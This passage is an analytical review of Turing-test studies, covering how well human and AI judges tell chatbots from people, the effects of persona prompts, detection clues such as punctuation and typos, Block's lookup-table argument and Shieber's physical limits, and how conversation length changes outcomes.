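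Informal writing was a much less reliable sign that someone was human. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 trial, judges often mentioned slang or abbreviations when they mistook a machine for a human, but rarely when they correctly recognised a real person, where they were more likely to mention a believable life story. The judges were relying on a clue that the researchers had planted by prompting the models to use slang.

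### Students and paid online judges

The undergraduates in the three-party study were harder to fool than the judges recruited through Prolific. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 69 per cent of its games against students and 76 per cent against Prolific judges, while Llama 3.1 won 45 and 65 per cent. Given the number of games played, chance could easily explain the gap for GPT-4.5, but not the larger gap for Llama.

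In the combined published counts for all six machines, the students picked the human in 61 per cent of their games and the Prolific judges did so in 47 per cent. UC San Diego described the students as "slightly better overall", which understates a 14-point difference.

The students did better than the Prolific judges with all but one of the types of question, and the largest differences were in games with questions about logic and maths or current events. The shared campus knowledge that Jones and Bergen propose as the cause therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should help mainly with questions about local matters, and it is hard to see how it would help with a maths problem. The students also asked more logic and maths questions, while the Prolific judges were more likely to ask about emotions or try to get the witness to say something taboo, but this difference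 can't explain why the students did better even when both groups asked the same type of question.

Shared background could still help, because a student may recognise how other students write, whatever the topic. But the students may instead have had an easier choice than the Prolific judges. The human witnesses came from the same group as the judges, and the average age was 21 among the students and 39 in the Prolific group. Judges therefore compared a machine playing a 19-year-old with real people of about that age in the student group, and mostly with much older people in the Prolific group. Having students question Prolific witnesses, and Prolific judges question student witnesses, would separate the two explanations.

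### Are the judges gullible?

An old objection to the test is that people see a mind in almost anything that answers them, so fooling them proves little. Jones and Bergen attribute this objection to a 1964 paper by the philosopher Keith Gunderson and to the 1995 paper by Hayes and Ford. The tendency is now called the ELIZA effect, after Weizenbaum's program, which some users believed understood them.

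ELIZA's results seem to support the objection. It won 31 of 133 games in the five-minute trials, about the same share as GPT-4o without a persona. Only about three in four judges recognised ELIZA as a machine, which *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* treats as evidence that something was wrong with the San Diego setup.

Some of those judges may not have been trying. If all 31 of ELIZA's wins came from guesses, judges must have guessed in about 62 of the 133 games, since a guess would pick ELIZA half the time. That figure is an upper limit, because some of the judges had reasons for choosing ELIZA.

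The reasons judges gave for choosing ELIZA as the human don't fit the ELIZA effect very well. The effect would lead judges to choose it because it seems to listen or understand, but one chose it because "they were sarcastic", and another explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Someone expecting an answer may find ELIZA's stock questions curt. These judges assumed that AI is polite and helpful, which is a good description of ChatGPT, but they hadn't considered that the program might be 60 years old.

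At least some of ELIZA's wins came from judges who mistakenly judged it by what they knew about modern AI. Jones and Bergen say that many of the judges who chose ELIZA reasoned this way, but they quote examples and don't give a count. They also accept that other judges may have been gullible or inattentive.

Judges' general credulity can't explain GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent, because a judge who thinks both witnesses seem human still has to choose one and would pick GPT-4.5 about half the time.

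A better version of the objection is that judges share mistaken ideas about how machines write. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, found good evidence of this. They asked 4,600 people to read short self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and Airbnb profiles, and to say which were written by people and which by language models. In the three main experiments, the readers were right only 50 to 52 per cent of the time. But they agreed with one another more often than they would have by chance, so they must have been using some of the same unhelpful clues.

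Readers tended to think a person had written a profile if, for example, it mentioned family or used the first person, although neither was a reliable sign of this. Jakesch and colleagues then trained software to predict which profiles readers would take for human, and used it to select machine-written ones. New readers called 66 per cent of the selected profiles human, compared with 52 per cent of those written by people.

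Jakesch and colleagues had only picked the outputs that matched the readers' prejudices. The language models had not improved between the two stages, and as the researchers say, writing about one's family does not require more intelligence. Such prejudices are harder to guard against than inattention. A weak program such as ELIZA shows whether judges are paying attention, but judges with the wrong idea of what a human sounds like may still recognize ELIZA as a machine and then rate a better machine as more human than a real person.

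### Expectations change

Jones and Bergen conclude that a judge compares each witness with a personal idea of how people behave and how AI behaves. This explains how a machine can seem more human to a judge than a real person does. It also means a machine's pass rate can change over time even if the machine doesn't.

One example is the judges who took ELIZA's rudeness as a sign that it was human. In the 1960s nobody had met a polite chatbot, so rudeness could not have counted as such a sign. Spelling and grammar may be another example. In data that Jakesch and colleagues collected before ChatGPT existed, readers were slightly more likely to attribute a profile to AI if it had grammatical problems, although such profiles were more often written by humans. In the San Diego study, judges gave typos as a reason for thinking a witness was human. The comparison is loose, because one group read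 profiles and the other held conversations, and some of the earlier readers already thought of mistakes as human.

Questions that help judges in one trial may also not help in a later one. In the 2023 trial, questions about humour or human experiences were among the tactics associated with the most accurate verdicts. In the three-party study, questions about human experiences were among those associated with the least accurate. Judges had also asked about knowledge and reasoning in 23 per cent of the 2023 games that Jones and Bergen classified, nearly twice the share in the later study. Perhaps people stopped expecting such questions to work, but the judges, machines and format were also different. Small talk rose from 27 to 61 per cent between the trials, which looks more like a change in how the researchers classified the questions than a change in what judges asked.

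The cleanest way to measure a change in the judges is to test the same machine at different times. ELIZA scored 22 per cent in both the 2023 and 2024 two-party trials, which gives no sign of a change. Between the five-minute and 15-minute versions of the three-party test, both run with Prolific judges, ELIZA fell from 27 to 17 per cent and Llama from 65 to 56 per cent. Judges may have become more suspicious in the months between the tests, or the extra ten minutes may have helped them. Llama's drop is small enough to be chance.

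Familiarity could also help the machines. According to *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), seeing more human and AI text mixed together online does not make people better at telling them apart, and may make AI text seem more human. Tracking such changes requires machines that stay available, such as ELIZA and the downloadable Llama 3.1.

### Knowledge and experience of AI

In the 2023 trial, judges who reported knowing more about language models were significantly more accurate, but judges who used chatbots more often were not. The three-party study found no consistent effect of knowledge or chatbot use. A few characteristics seemed to matter in one group of judges, such as gender in the Prolific group, but none mattered in both groups, and none mattered in the 15-minute study.

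These null results are weaker evidence than they appear. Each judge in the five-minute study played only four games, each against a machine from a different category, and each judge in the 15-minute study played two. Someone who gets three out of four right may be skilled or lucky, so a moderate effect of knowledge could easily go undetected. The judges also rated their own knowledge, and a person who has read about how language models work may feel well informed without having looked closely at how they write.

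Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found a much larger effect from experience of using language models for writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, they hired freelancers to read magazine and news articles and say whether a person or a machine had written each one. Four of the readers either never used language models or used them only for things other than writing. These four detected 57 per cent of the machine-written articles but also attributed just over half of the human ones to a machine, so they were barely better than chance. They still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5.

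A fifth reader, who edited machine-written text every day, got almost everything right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. On the first 60 articles, the five experts detected 93 per cent of the machine-written ones and wrongly suspected 3 or 4 per cent of the human ones. Over 300 articles, from three models, the majority vote of the five was wrong once. They had no training or feedback during the study.

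The experts were less accurate individually than when their votes were combined. Each was right about 79 to 96 per cent of the time over the whole set, and this individual accuracy is what matters for a Turing test in which each judge decides alone. Even so, nine readers are enough to show a difference this large, though too few to show how common such people are.

This is probably compatible with the null results, because the San Diego survey asked how often people talked to chatbots, whereas the experts spent their working days correcting what language models write. In an experiment with 254 Czech speakers, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*) also found that how often people used AI did not predict how well they recognised it. Of the people who signed up for the Finnish test, 83 per cent used language models, yet Segersven and Henttonen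 found that the judges did no better than chance and often relied on misleading clues.

It is less certain that the experts would do as well in a live game. They read edited articles of up to 1,000 words, while a judge in San Diego got a handful of messages of at most 300 characters each. Unlike the experts, though, the judge could ask questions.

One expert's mistakes suggest how a persona prompt might work on such judges. This expert treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, which caused no trouble with earlier models. But OpenAI's o1-pro wrote more informally, and the expert detected only five of its 30 articles. When Russell and colleagues told o1-pro to avoid the signs the experts had listed, this expert detected none of the 30 resulting articles, while the other four still detected at least 26. The San Diego persona also used slang, so a judge like this expert might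 well have chosen it over a real person as the human.

Jones and Bergen recommend recruiting experts in AI or psychology to see whether anyone can reliably detect the machines. People who edit machine-written text for a living would be a better choice. If they could identify GPT-4.5 nine times out of ten, nobody could say it was indistinguishable from a person, although it would still have fooled the ordinary judges. Turing wanted jurors who were not experts on machines, so by his 1952 rules the editors' success would not count against GPT-4.5.

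### Pay and practice

Most judges in these trials gained nothing from being right. Students who take part for course credit get the same credit however carefully they judge, so poor results might reflect a lack of effort.

Trying harder doesn't help judges much if they rely on the wrong clues. In their experiment with dating profiles, Jakesch and colleagues offered some readers extra money for accurate answers. Those readers were right 51.6 per cent of the time, which is still close to chance.

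The enhanced version of the live test in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* also used a bonus. Participants earned 50 cents for taking part and another 50 cents if the judge identified the machine. Because the human witness got the bonus too, both people had a reason to cooperate, as Turing had intended. A short quiz removed people who had not understood the instructions. The language model failed this version but passed the simple one, in which participants received a flat fee and talked to a single partner for two minutes.

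The bonus may not have contributed to the difference, because the enhanced version also lasted longer and let judges compare two witnesses. Every partner in the simple version was a machine, so it also had no human baseline.

The evidence that practice helps is better, but mixed. Jakesch and colleagues told some readers of professional profiles after each answer whether it was right, but these readers still scored only 51.2 per cent. In 2025, Milička and colleagues tried a similar method and got a different result. Their participants saw pairs of Czech texts of about 100 words each, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and had to pick the human one. Half learned the answer after every pair, and the others saw only their overall score at the end.

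Participants without feedback picked the human text 55 per cent of the time, and those with feedback 65 per cent. In three-party test terms, feedback cut the machine's win rate from 45 to 35 per cent. Nobody told the participants what to look for. They had only 17 scored pairs and were still improving, so 65 per cent probably understates what they could do by the end.

The two studies' results may differ because they used different models. Jakesch and colleagues trained theirs specifically to write profiles, whereas Milička and colleagues used an ordinary GPT-4o, whose writing may have had more consistent patterns for people to learn. Choosing between two texts is also easier than judging one alone. A persona prompt might hide some of those patterns, so the Czech result can't be assumed to apply to GPT-4.5 playing a shy teenager.

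Feedback also made confidence a better sign of accuracy. Without it, people were least accurate when they felt most certain, and did worse than chance at the top of the confidence scale. Several were wrong almost every time, probably because they firmly believed a theory about AI writing that was the opposite of the truth. With feedback, very confident people were usually right. The judges in the San Diego study never learned after a game whether they had picked the human, so anyone who started with a wrong theory could keep it for all four games.

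## Transcript readers, machine judges and the clues left in the text

Judges may fail to tell a machine from a person because the machine's messages contain nothing that distinguishes them from a person's, in which case no judge could do better than chance. They may also fail because they missed a clue that was in the text. The same pass rate can therefore result from the machine's writing or mainly from the judges' failure to notice a clue.

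When a judge fails to identify a machine from its text, researchers can test whether the judge missed a clue by showing the same text to another person or program. If the second judge reliably picks out the machine, the text contained a clue. If not, a better judge might still succeed, so no experiment can prove that a machine's writing contains no clue.

### Reading other people's conversations

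In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues gave 500 transcripts of earlier games to new judges. The judges were people who had not taken part in the conversations (the displaced test) or the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (the inverted test).

The people who asked the questions were right about whether a witness was human or AI 64.8 per cent of the time. People who only read the transcripts were right 48.6 per cent of the time, and GPT-4, acting as a judge, was right 36.4 per cent of the time. In the transcript test, the best GPT-4 witness was judged human in 78 per cent of verdicts, compared with 58 per cent for real people.

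Asking the questions seemed to help a great deal, but the questioners and the readers came from different populations, so the readers may have been worse judges. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges* (2025), avoided this problem by drawing both groups from the same population and running both halves of the study over the same period. Fifty readers each judged 50 transcripts from the experiment in which students had called GPT-4o human slightly more often than they called real people human.

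This time the questioners were right in 64 per cent of games and the readers in 60 per cent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Most of the 16-point difference in 2024 probably came from who the readers were. The readers could not follow up a suspicious answer or see how long each reply took, so they did surprisingly well to come this close to the questioners. Perhaps the questioners did not use their advantage well, which would fit the amount of small talk in these games.

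The readers recognised ELIZA as a machine 88 per cent of the time, so they were not careless. Yet they called GPT-4o human more often than they called real people human, 84 per cent of the time against 73, when its prompt told it to write informally and make mistakes. When the prompt only told it to persuade the judge, they called it human 30 per cent of the time.

GPT-4o also judged the transcripts and was right 49 per cent of the time, which Rathi, Bergen and Jones describe as significantly worse than people. It recognised 92 per cent of the real people but only 25 per cent of the machines, and it called 81 per cent of all witnesses human when only 36 per cent were. Any judge that usually answers "human" will score badly when most of the witnesses are machines.

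Corrected for bias, GPT-4o's sensitivity (d′, which is 0 for a judge who can't tell the two sources apart) is about 0.73, slightly higher than the human readers' at about 0.69. Imitation detectability, the average of the two kinds of correct answer, is still higher for the readers, at 0.63 compared with 0.59. Since GPT-4o did better on one measure and the readers on the other, the difference in skill was probably small. GPT-4o could find some of the clues, but it needed far too much evidence before calling a witness a machine.

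### The experiment with short stories

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues published the most direct attempt to determine whether a clue is absent from the text or present but missed. They call an absent clue a failure of encoding and a missed clue a failure of readout. They took their material from Strange Stories, a psychological test of how well people understand what others think and intend. Each story describes something like a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and ends with a question about why a character acted or spoke that way.

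Zhao and colleagues collected written answers to eight stories from people and two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5. They kept only fully correct answers, so that nobody could identify the source from a misunderstanding of the story. They paired each machine answer with a human answer to the same story, which gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

Each of the 3,824 human judges read one story and one pair of answers, and made one choice. Half had to pick the answer written by the machine and half the one written by the person. GPT-4 and GPT-5 did the same task, each with the pairs that contained its own answers. These are the d′ values:

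| Judge | Machine text | Asked to find the machine | Asked to find the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People's d′ scores correspond roughly to being right 75 per cent of the time with GPT-4's text. With GPT-5's text, they were right about 65 per cent of the time when looking for the machine and 55 per cent when looking for the human. GPT-5 as a judge was right nearly 90 per cent of the time. Its d′ was close to the maximum of about 2.6, a limit set by using eight verdicts per pair and the usual correction for perfect scores. Zhao and colleagues did not divide by √2, so the d′ values look larger than they would in a two-party test.

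People did better when asked to find the machine than when asked to find the human, even though identifying one also identifies the other. This may be because they have a clearer idea of how machines write than of how people do. Judges in the San Diego three-party study had to pick the human, so if the effect carries over to conversation, that instruction helped the machines a little.

GPT-4 had a negative score because it tended to choose the longer answer even when it was looking for the human. The longer answer was usually the machine's, so this tendency usually led it to the right answer only when it was looking for the machine.

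### How much information the answers contained

To measure the clues themselves, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a program that predicts which answer is the human one. It compares the two answers on 12 features of writing, multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results:

*score = w₁ × (difference in length) + w₂ × (difference in typos) + … + w₁₂ × (difference in factual errors)*

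The other features include punctuation, repetition, variety of vocabulary and references to emotion. Logistic regression finds the weights that best fit pairs whose sources are known, and converts the score into a probability.

The classifier picked the human answer 98 per cent of the time when the machine was GPT-4 and 93 per cent when it was GPT-5. This suggests GPT-5's answers were a little closer to human ones, but the interval around the difference runs from about 0.4 to 11 percentage points. The human answers also came from a different group of people in each comparison, which may explain part of the difference.

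People's results fell much further than the classifier's. Their d′ dropped by more than 40 per cent when looking for the machine and by three-quarters when looking for the human. Most of the clues were still in GPT-5's writing, and the judges were missing them. If most of the clues had gone, the classifier should have become much worse too.

The weights suggest why. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's. GPT-5's were about as long as people's but could be identified by their denser punctuation and fewer typos. Human judges made little use of these signs and kept treating longer answers as a sign of a machine, which had worked for GPT-4. Judges who often used chatbots did rely on punctuation and typos when looking for the machine, and were more accurate, but they had no such advantage when looking for the human.

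Comparing the judges with the classifier is unfair to the judges, because the classifier learned from labelled answers to the same eight stories, while each person saw one pair and got no feedback. Its 93 per cent shows that the text contains clues that a trained judge can use. GPT-5 is a better comparison because it had no training for this task, although it may have had an advantage in judging text it had written itself.

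The experiment also differs greatly from an imitation game in which the model is trying hard to pass as human. The judges read short written answers and could not ask questions, and nobody told the models to pass as human or gave them a persona. A good persona prompt might remove the clues that the classifier used. The prompt in the San Diego study tells the model to leave out apostrophes and "Never use a period at the end of your sentences".

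### The clues in the San Diego games

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, tested software judges on conversations and personas, using 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party study. The judges had to identify which conversation in each pair was between two people. They included several language models and GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of machine-written text. The table compares their accuracy with that of the people who had played the games.

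| Judge | All pairs | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPTZero | 89% | 91% or less | 87% or more |

According to the published totals, GPTZero was right about 498 pairs, including 36 of the 61 with ELIZA. Even if it made no mistakes with the other machines that lacked a persona, it must have been right about at least 237 of the 271 pairs in which the machine had one.

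GPT-4.5 and Llama with a persona had beaten real people in most of these games, but a detector could still identify them from the same messages at least 87 per cent of the time. The human judges had therefore missed a clue, though they may not have been able to see it. Hager and colleagues found that a program that only counted words did no better than chance, whereas a small language model trained on the labelled transcripts reached 78 per cent. The clue evidently lies in how the words are combined.

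The persona lowered the language models' accuracy by about 36 percentage points, compared with 29 for people. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 stayed slightly above chance, and giving Opus more time to reason made almost no difference. GPTZero had the opposite weakness. It identified ELIZA in only 59 per cent of pairs, while both language models identified it in every pair. ELIZA doesn't choose its words the way a language model does, so its text offers few clues to a detector built to find language models.

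Hager and colleagues point out that the best judges were newer than the machines they judged and may have seen similar text in training. GPTZero might do worse against future models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* that simple classifiers also beat human judges on most tasks in a study of six kinds of imitation.

GPTZero analyses patterns in text and tells humans from machines better than people do, so accuracy alone is poor evidence that a judge understands minds. This challenges Stuart Watt's idea that the inverted test, which he proposed in 1996, would reveal whether a machine had a "naive psychology", an everyday understanding of other minds. A machine would pass his test by making the same distinctions as people, including the same mistakes.

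### Chatbots that asked their own questions

Other studies suggest that machines are very poor judges. In *When machines judge humanness* (*Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, 2026), researchers in Paris had seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ask hidden witnesses up to ten questions each. The witnesses were people or the same models, and the judges recognised a machine in only three tests.

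News reports disagreed about the number of tests. Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, reported three correct identifications in 238 tests, while Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, gave the total as 98. The detection rate should be based on 98, which is the number of tests with machines. Müller reports that 20 members of the research group served as the human witnesses, and 20 people questioned by seven judges account for 140 of the 238 tests, which leaves 98. The judges therefore caught 3 per cent of the machines.

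All three detections were in the group with a minimal prompt, a rate of 6.1 per cent (three in 49). That prompt only told the model to hide that it was an AI and write like a human. A longer prompt asked for a consistent personality, short and varied answers and occasional small mistakes, and no judge caught a machine that used it.

The judges also estimated how likely each witness was to be human. The average was 88 per cent for machines and 78 per cent for people, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The judges were therefore responding to some clue in the text that separated the two groups, but they associated it with the wrong group, much as GPT-4 did with length in the story experiment.

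Poor questions may have contributed. The chatbots asked most often about emotions, memories and behaviour, and human judges in San Diego had also learned little from questions about human experiences. The chatbots most often based their verdicts on whether the witness's personality seemed authentic and its emotions credible, but these stated reasons may be inaccurate. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 usually named features that had influenced its choices but sometimes misstated which way they had influenced them. For example, it said that greater detail suggested a machine, although it was more likely to judge detailed text to be human.

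Machine judges also did badly in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, which used three-minute group chats with four participants each. The human participants were 72 per cent accurate, compared with 47 per cent for the models. The models were small ones that anyone can download, and they also called others human too often.

The human score is less impressive than it looks. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* gives the chance score as 12.5 per cent, because a judge had to label all three companions correctly. But the human judges were right only half the time when they called a companion human, and they identified 66 per cent of the humans. If these figures count each companion separately, about 28 per cent of the companions were human, and a judge who called every companion a machine would also have been right 72 per cent of the time. The human judges still had some skill, since by the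 same calculation they called only about a quarter of the machines human.

Message length and spelling both offered clues to which writers were human. Human messages averaged 5.3 words, while the models' messages were more than three times as long, and people made about twice as many spelling mistakes. The models judging the transcripts had access to these clues but did not use them well.

Machine judges were no better with speech. In *Human or Machine?*, nine models listened to recorded dialogues and averaged 45 per cent accuracy. The best model reached 63 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for people. Several models called most dialogues human.

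### Why the results differ

The form of the question is one likely reason. In the Paris study, a judge assessed one witness at a time and could call every witness human. In the studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Hager and colleagues, the judge had to choose between a person and a machine, so a leaning towards "human" could not produce the same mistake every time. Comparison also seems to help. GPTZero's accuracy was 77 per cent when it labelled the San Diego conversations one by one, 12 percentage points lower than when it compared two.

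The Paris judges were also older models. In the benchmark by Hager and colleagues, which gave every judge the same pairs, GPT-4 was right 48 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 60 per cent, well below Claude Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is older than both Opus models, so it might have judged poorly even if it could have compared two witnesses. But newer models are not always better judges, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below chance.

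The witnesses' instructions explain less. Trying to pass must have made the Paris machines harder to detect than GPT-5 in the story experiment, which was not trying to. But 46 of the 49 machines with a minimal prompt also went undetected, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 detected 96 per cent of the San Diego machines that had no persona, even though most of them had been told to convince the judge that they were human.

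Researchers could distinguish between the remaining explanations using the conversations they already have. They could pair each Paris machine with a person questioned by the same chatbot, then ask the original seven judges and some newer models to pick the human. If the original judges did well with pairs, the format would be the main reason for their earlier failure. If only the newer models did well, the age of the judges would matter more. If both groups failed, the next explanation to consider would be that the questions drew out answers with too few clues for any of these judges to use.

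## How the length of the conversation matters

A longer conversation gives the judge more text in which to spot a clue and more chances to ask a question that reveals one. Length also affects what a pass can prove, because a machine could pass a short enough test using prepared answers.

### A machine with every reply stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour-long conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies make sense. To give the machine a personality, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and sends the next line. After each later message, it finds a conversation that matches everything typed so far and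 again sends the next line, until the hour is up.

The machine would have a sensible reply to anything the judge typed, but it would only be searching a list. Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and credited the programmers for its replies. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a machine produces its replies as well as on whether they are sensible. That would refute the behaviourist reading of the test, on which only behaviour counts.

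The list would have to be enormous. Suppose the judge can choose from 10,000 sensible messages at each turn, and the machine stores one reply for every history, meaning every sequence of messages the judge might have sent:

*number of histories = 10,000<sup>number of turns</sup>*

A program that stores a reply for every possible conversation history would need 100 million replies for two turns, 10<sup>16</sup> for four and 10<sup>48</sup> for twelve. At about 100 characters a reply, a very large data centre could hold the four-turn version, but a million people each writing one reply a second would need more than 300 years to produce it. Storing the twelve-turn version at one atom per reply would take nearly one per cent of the atoms in the Earth.

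Block considered this objection and put the number of possible hour-long conversations at 10<sup>1500</sup>. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, but Block had described such a machine without contradicting himself.

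He also suggested that people in a long test misread messages, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only has to match most people might need just a few small tables and some tricks like ELIZA's.

Another objection is that the programmers must know the length of the test in advance, so the organisers could defeat the machine by choosing the length at random. Block replied that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years.

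### How long a table could last

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) accepted that Block's machine is logically possible and asked how long a test it could pass in the actual universe. He first compared the test to throwing darts at a board. If 75 of 100 randomly thrown darts land on red, red probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, if judges pick their questions at random from everything they could ask, and the machine answers three-quarters of them sensibly, it can probably answer at least half of all possible questions sensibly. With 100 samples the chance of being wrong is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>.

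A table that covers half of all possible conversations is still astronomically large, so Shieber estimated how much information the universe could store. He assumed one bit in every region 10<sup>−35</sup> metres across, the smallest scale with any meaning in physics, and arrived at a generous limit of 10<sup>200</sup> bits. The table doubles in size with each extra bit of conversation, so it exceeds this limit after about log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>200</sup>), or roughly 670 bits. English carries only about one bit per character because most letters are easy to predict from the ones before. The longest conversation the table could cover is therefore about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say.

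The estimate hardly depends on how much information the universe can hold. If that capacity were 10<sup>1000</sup> times as large, the limit would rise to only 800 words.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) lowered the limit on how long a memorizing machine could converse to about 27 seconds of speech by accounting for signal travel time, since a reply stored on the far side of the universe would take billions of years to arrive. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit of storage in every cubic centimetre could keep up a conversation for 5.6 seconds. In his blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber describes a test of a few seconds as "no Turing Test at all".

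These times assume speech at 200 words a minute, and typed tests are much slower. In the five-minute games in San Diego, a judge typically sent each witness about four messages. At ten words a message, that makes 40 words, fewer than the roughly 90 that can be spoken in 27 seconds. A typical game was therefore too short to rule out every table that physics allows, but long enough to rule out the mile-radius machine, which would run out after about 19 words.

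The models that passed are far too small to work like Block's machine. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits at two bytes each. A table covering four turns with 10,000 options at each turn would need 10<sup>16</sup> replies, so Llama can't store one and must compute most of what it writes.

Shieber's argument holds only if judges draw their questions from the whole range of possible questions, but real judges mostly make small talk. If there are only 20 messages a judge is likely to send at each turn, a table for four turns needs 160,000 replies, which a small team could write in a few months. Passing a four-turn test therefore proves much less when the judge makes small talk than when the questions are unpredictable.

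Block also imagined a computer that avoids the storage problem, though he thought it was arguably not intelligent either. It calculates the movement of every particle in a person's body and types whatever that person would have typed. Because it keeps solving the same equations, it could converse for a decade as easily as for an hour. Shieber claims only to have defeated the argument from stored replies, and says that some other argument against the test might still succeed.

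### Fifteen minutes instead of five

The best evidence on whether extra time helps judges catch a language model comes from the 15-minute version of the San Diego test. Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new participants from Prolific, who played 396 games. Each participant was the judge in two games and a witness in two. Judges could not finish early, so every game lasted the full 15 minutes. The median conversation with each witness contained 22 messages, compared with eight in the five-minute games.

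The students who had played the five-minute version took no part, so the fair comparison is with the earlier Prolific judges:

| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 111 of 147 (76%) | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 89 of 150 (59%) |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 90 of 139 (65%) | 84 of 151 (56%) |
| ELIZA | 20 of 73 (27%) | 16 of 95 (17%) |

Jones and Bergen counted GPT-5 and Llama as having passed because neither win rate was significantly below 50 per cent. GPT-5's was above 50 per cent, but the difference was only marginally significant after they corrected for running several tests. Llama's difference from 50 per cent could easily have been due to chance.

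Comparing GPT-5's 59 per cent with GPT-4.5's overall 73 per cent does not isolate the effect of conversation length, because the models also differ and the 73 per cent includes the students, who were harder to fool.

Llama is a better guide because it played both versions with the same persona. Its win rate was nine points lower in the longer games, but with this many games the true change could be anything from a rise of two points to a fall of 20. ELIZA's fell by 11 points, with a similar margin of error. The average of the two is a fall of about ten points, with a range of roughly 1 to 18 if the games are treated as independent, so the judges in the longer games probably did better.

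Jones and Bergen describe the models' conversational ability as "robust to substantially longer interactions". This is fair in that Llama still passed. It is less safe to assume that Llama would also pass after an hour, because if the nine-point fall with ten extra minutes is real, even longer conversations could bring a further fall.

The extra time may not have caused the drop, because different people judged the longer games, months later. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to recruit one group of judges, assign them at random to 5- or 15-minute games and give them all the same model. They would need about 450 games at each length for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop the size of Llama's.

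The five-minute games also varied in length, since those judges could stop whenever they liked. Judges were more accurate in longer games against Llama and less accurate in longer games against ELIZA. A judge who recognises ELIZA at once has little reason to continue, so the long ELIZA games are mostly the ones in which the judge was unsure. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that talking to ELIZA for longer makes it more convincing.

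### Counting messages instead of minutes

In a five-minute test, the judge divides the time between two witnesses and waits while they type. That leaves about four messages to each witness, or 11 in the 15-minute version. A judge who uses two of the four on greetings has only two left for identifying the machine.

The Finnish games lasted at least half an hour but averaged only about five questions, so they were closer in number of exchanges to San Diego's five-minute games than to its 15-minute ones. Trials would be easier to compare if researchers always reported the number and length of the judge's messages.

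In a simple model, if each exchange gives judges an independent clue of the same strength, their sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of the number of exchanges. Going from four exchanges to 11 multiplies d′ by √(11 ÷ 4), or about 1.66. For ELIZA, this predicts a fall in the pass rate from 27 to 16 per cent, and the actual figure was 17.

The model predicts the wrong direction of change for Llama's win rate. The Prolific judges had preferred Llama to real people after four exchanges, so more clues of the same kind should have made judges surer of their mistake and raised its win rate to 73 per cent, but it fell to 56. The later messages may have exposed faults that don't appear early on, such as a contradiction or a joke repeated too often, or the new judges may have been less impressed by the persona from the start. With so few games, chance could also explain much of the difference.

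Within the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer. But judges chose their own pace, and those who sent many short messages may not have asked better questions than those who sent a few careful ones.

### Longer threads to read

Extra text might help less when the judge can't choose what to ask. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Collective Turing Test*, using group discussions from Reddit. They kept the structure of each real discussion, including who replied to whom and roughly how long each comment was, but replaced the comments with new ones written by GPT-4o or Llama 3. The models had instructions to behave like Reddit users but no individual personas.

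Readers saw the real and the artificial discussion side by side and had to pick the real one. The discussions contained 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments. Across 1,205 judgements, the 203 readers were right 61 per cent of the time overall, 66 per cent for GPT-4o and 56 per cent for Llama.

Bouleimen and colleagues predicted that longer discussions would be easier to judge, but they found no significant effect of length. Their fitted line rises by only about four percentage points between one comment and 16. The uncertainty ranges from a fall of five points to a rise of about 12, which rules out a dramatic improvement but leaves room for one large enough to be useful.

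Accuracy seemed to peak at eight comments and drop back almost to chance at 16. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that readers lost concentration, which is plausible for people reading two long threads in a paid online study. However, only the eight-comment discussions differed significantly from the single comments, and with five such comparisons, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

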